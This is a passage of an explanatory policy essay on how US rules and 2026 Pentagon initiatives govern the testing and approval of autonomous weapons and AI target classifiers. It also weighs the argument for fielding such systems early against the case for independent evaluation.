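### What American rules require

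The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy, requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The armed services must also watch for changes in the design or the environment that make further tests necessary. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These weapons need a new review if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covers.

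On paper, this deals with much of what went wrong when Maven moved. A weapon approved for desert would need further tests, and possibly a new review, before it went to a snowy forest. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and other systems that are not weapons, so software that only marks vehicles for an analyst probably falls outside it. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, though not from testing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

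On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. News coverage up to 2 December 2026 shows no sign of a new version. The department may have issued one without publicity, but the 2023 text is the latest known.

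The memorandum also orders testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI across the national security agencies, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for review. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a sensible aim, but testers can confirm that a system meets it only for the conditions they try.

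Other policies from the same year favour speed. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that creates a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the board is to deal with. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, said that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks".

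Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of it, though this is no evidence that it has done so for a weapon test. The board cannot waive laws passed by Congress. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires teams to assess AI, among other things.

A memorandum on counter-drone systems, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, shows how faster approval can work in practice. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must use other services' existing test results when commanders face the same threat, and must grant interim approval when testing points to a low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time, and repeating an identical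 test adds little. But a camera-based system that identifies a drone over sand may not identify the same drone over snow, so the rule works for such systems only if approvers count a new background as a material change.

### Fielding early and learning in use

Supporters of rapid deployment make a serious argument that using classifiers in the field supplies the images that testing lacks. Ukraine has its archive because its forces fought with drones, and no test range could have produced it. The January strategy, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, calls for the department to "weaponize learning speed". CSIS points out that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". An army that waits for complete tests may also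 lose soldiers whom an imperfect detector would have saved.

CSIS wants American forces to experiment now in their own training and exercises, and to analyse performance after each mission while they expand autonomy step by step. The department's plans give more weight to combat. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the programme's leaders wrote in a 19 October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems expand. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

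Combat tests a system in the right conditions, but if the officers who judge the results see mostly successful strikes, the system will look better than it is. Testers may also lack independence. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate proposal would give a new command for robotic and autonomous systems its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The command would then have a reason to pass the systems it had paid for.

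Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but they say the Pentagon's ability to evaluate AI has not kept up. In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a system when nobody has worked out where it fails, and then stop using it. The analysts at Baladogle came to distrust Maven's first algorithms and stopped using them.

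Kane and Chaudhry write mainly about large language models, which they contrast with older military AI that does one task and stays fixed. Their worry also applies to image classifiers, which no longer stay fixed because of overnight retraining. Their claim that the June memorandum names no office responsible for assurance is a little too harsh, because it requires the defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods. They are right that it directs no money to the work.

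The two sides disagree more about what a system may do while people are still learning about it than about learning in use. An army can run a new classifier on live video and store its answers while analysts work without seeing them. It can later compare the two sets of answers to score the classifier on real terrain, in real weather and against a real opponent, without anyone acting on the classifier's mistakes. The comparison still includes the analysts' own misses, and someone has to spend time resolving the disagreements. Commanders who are losing a war may decide that they cannot wait even for this test.
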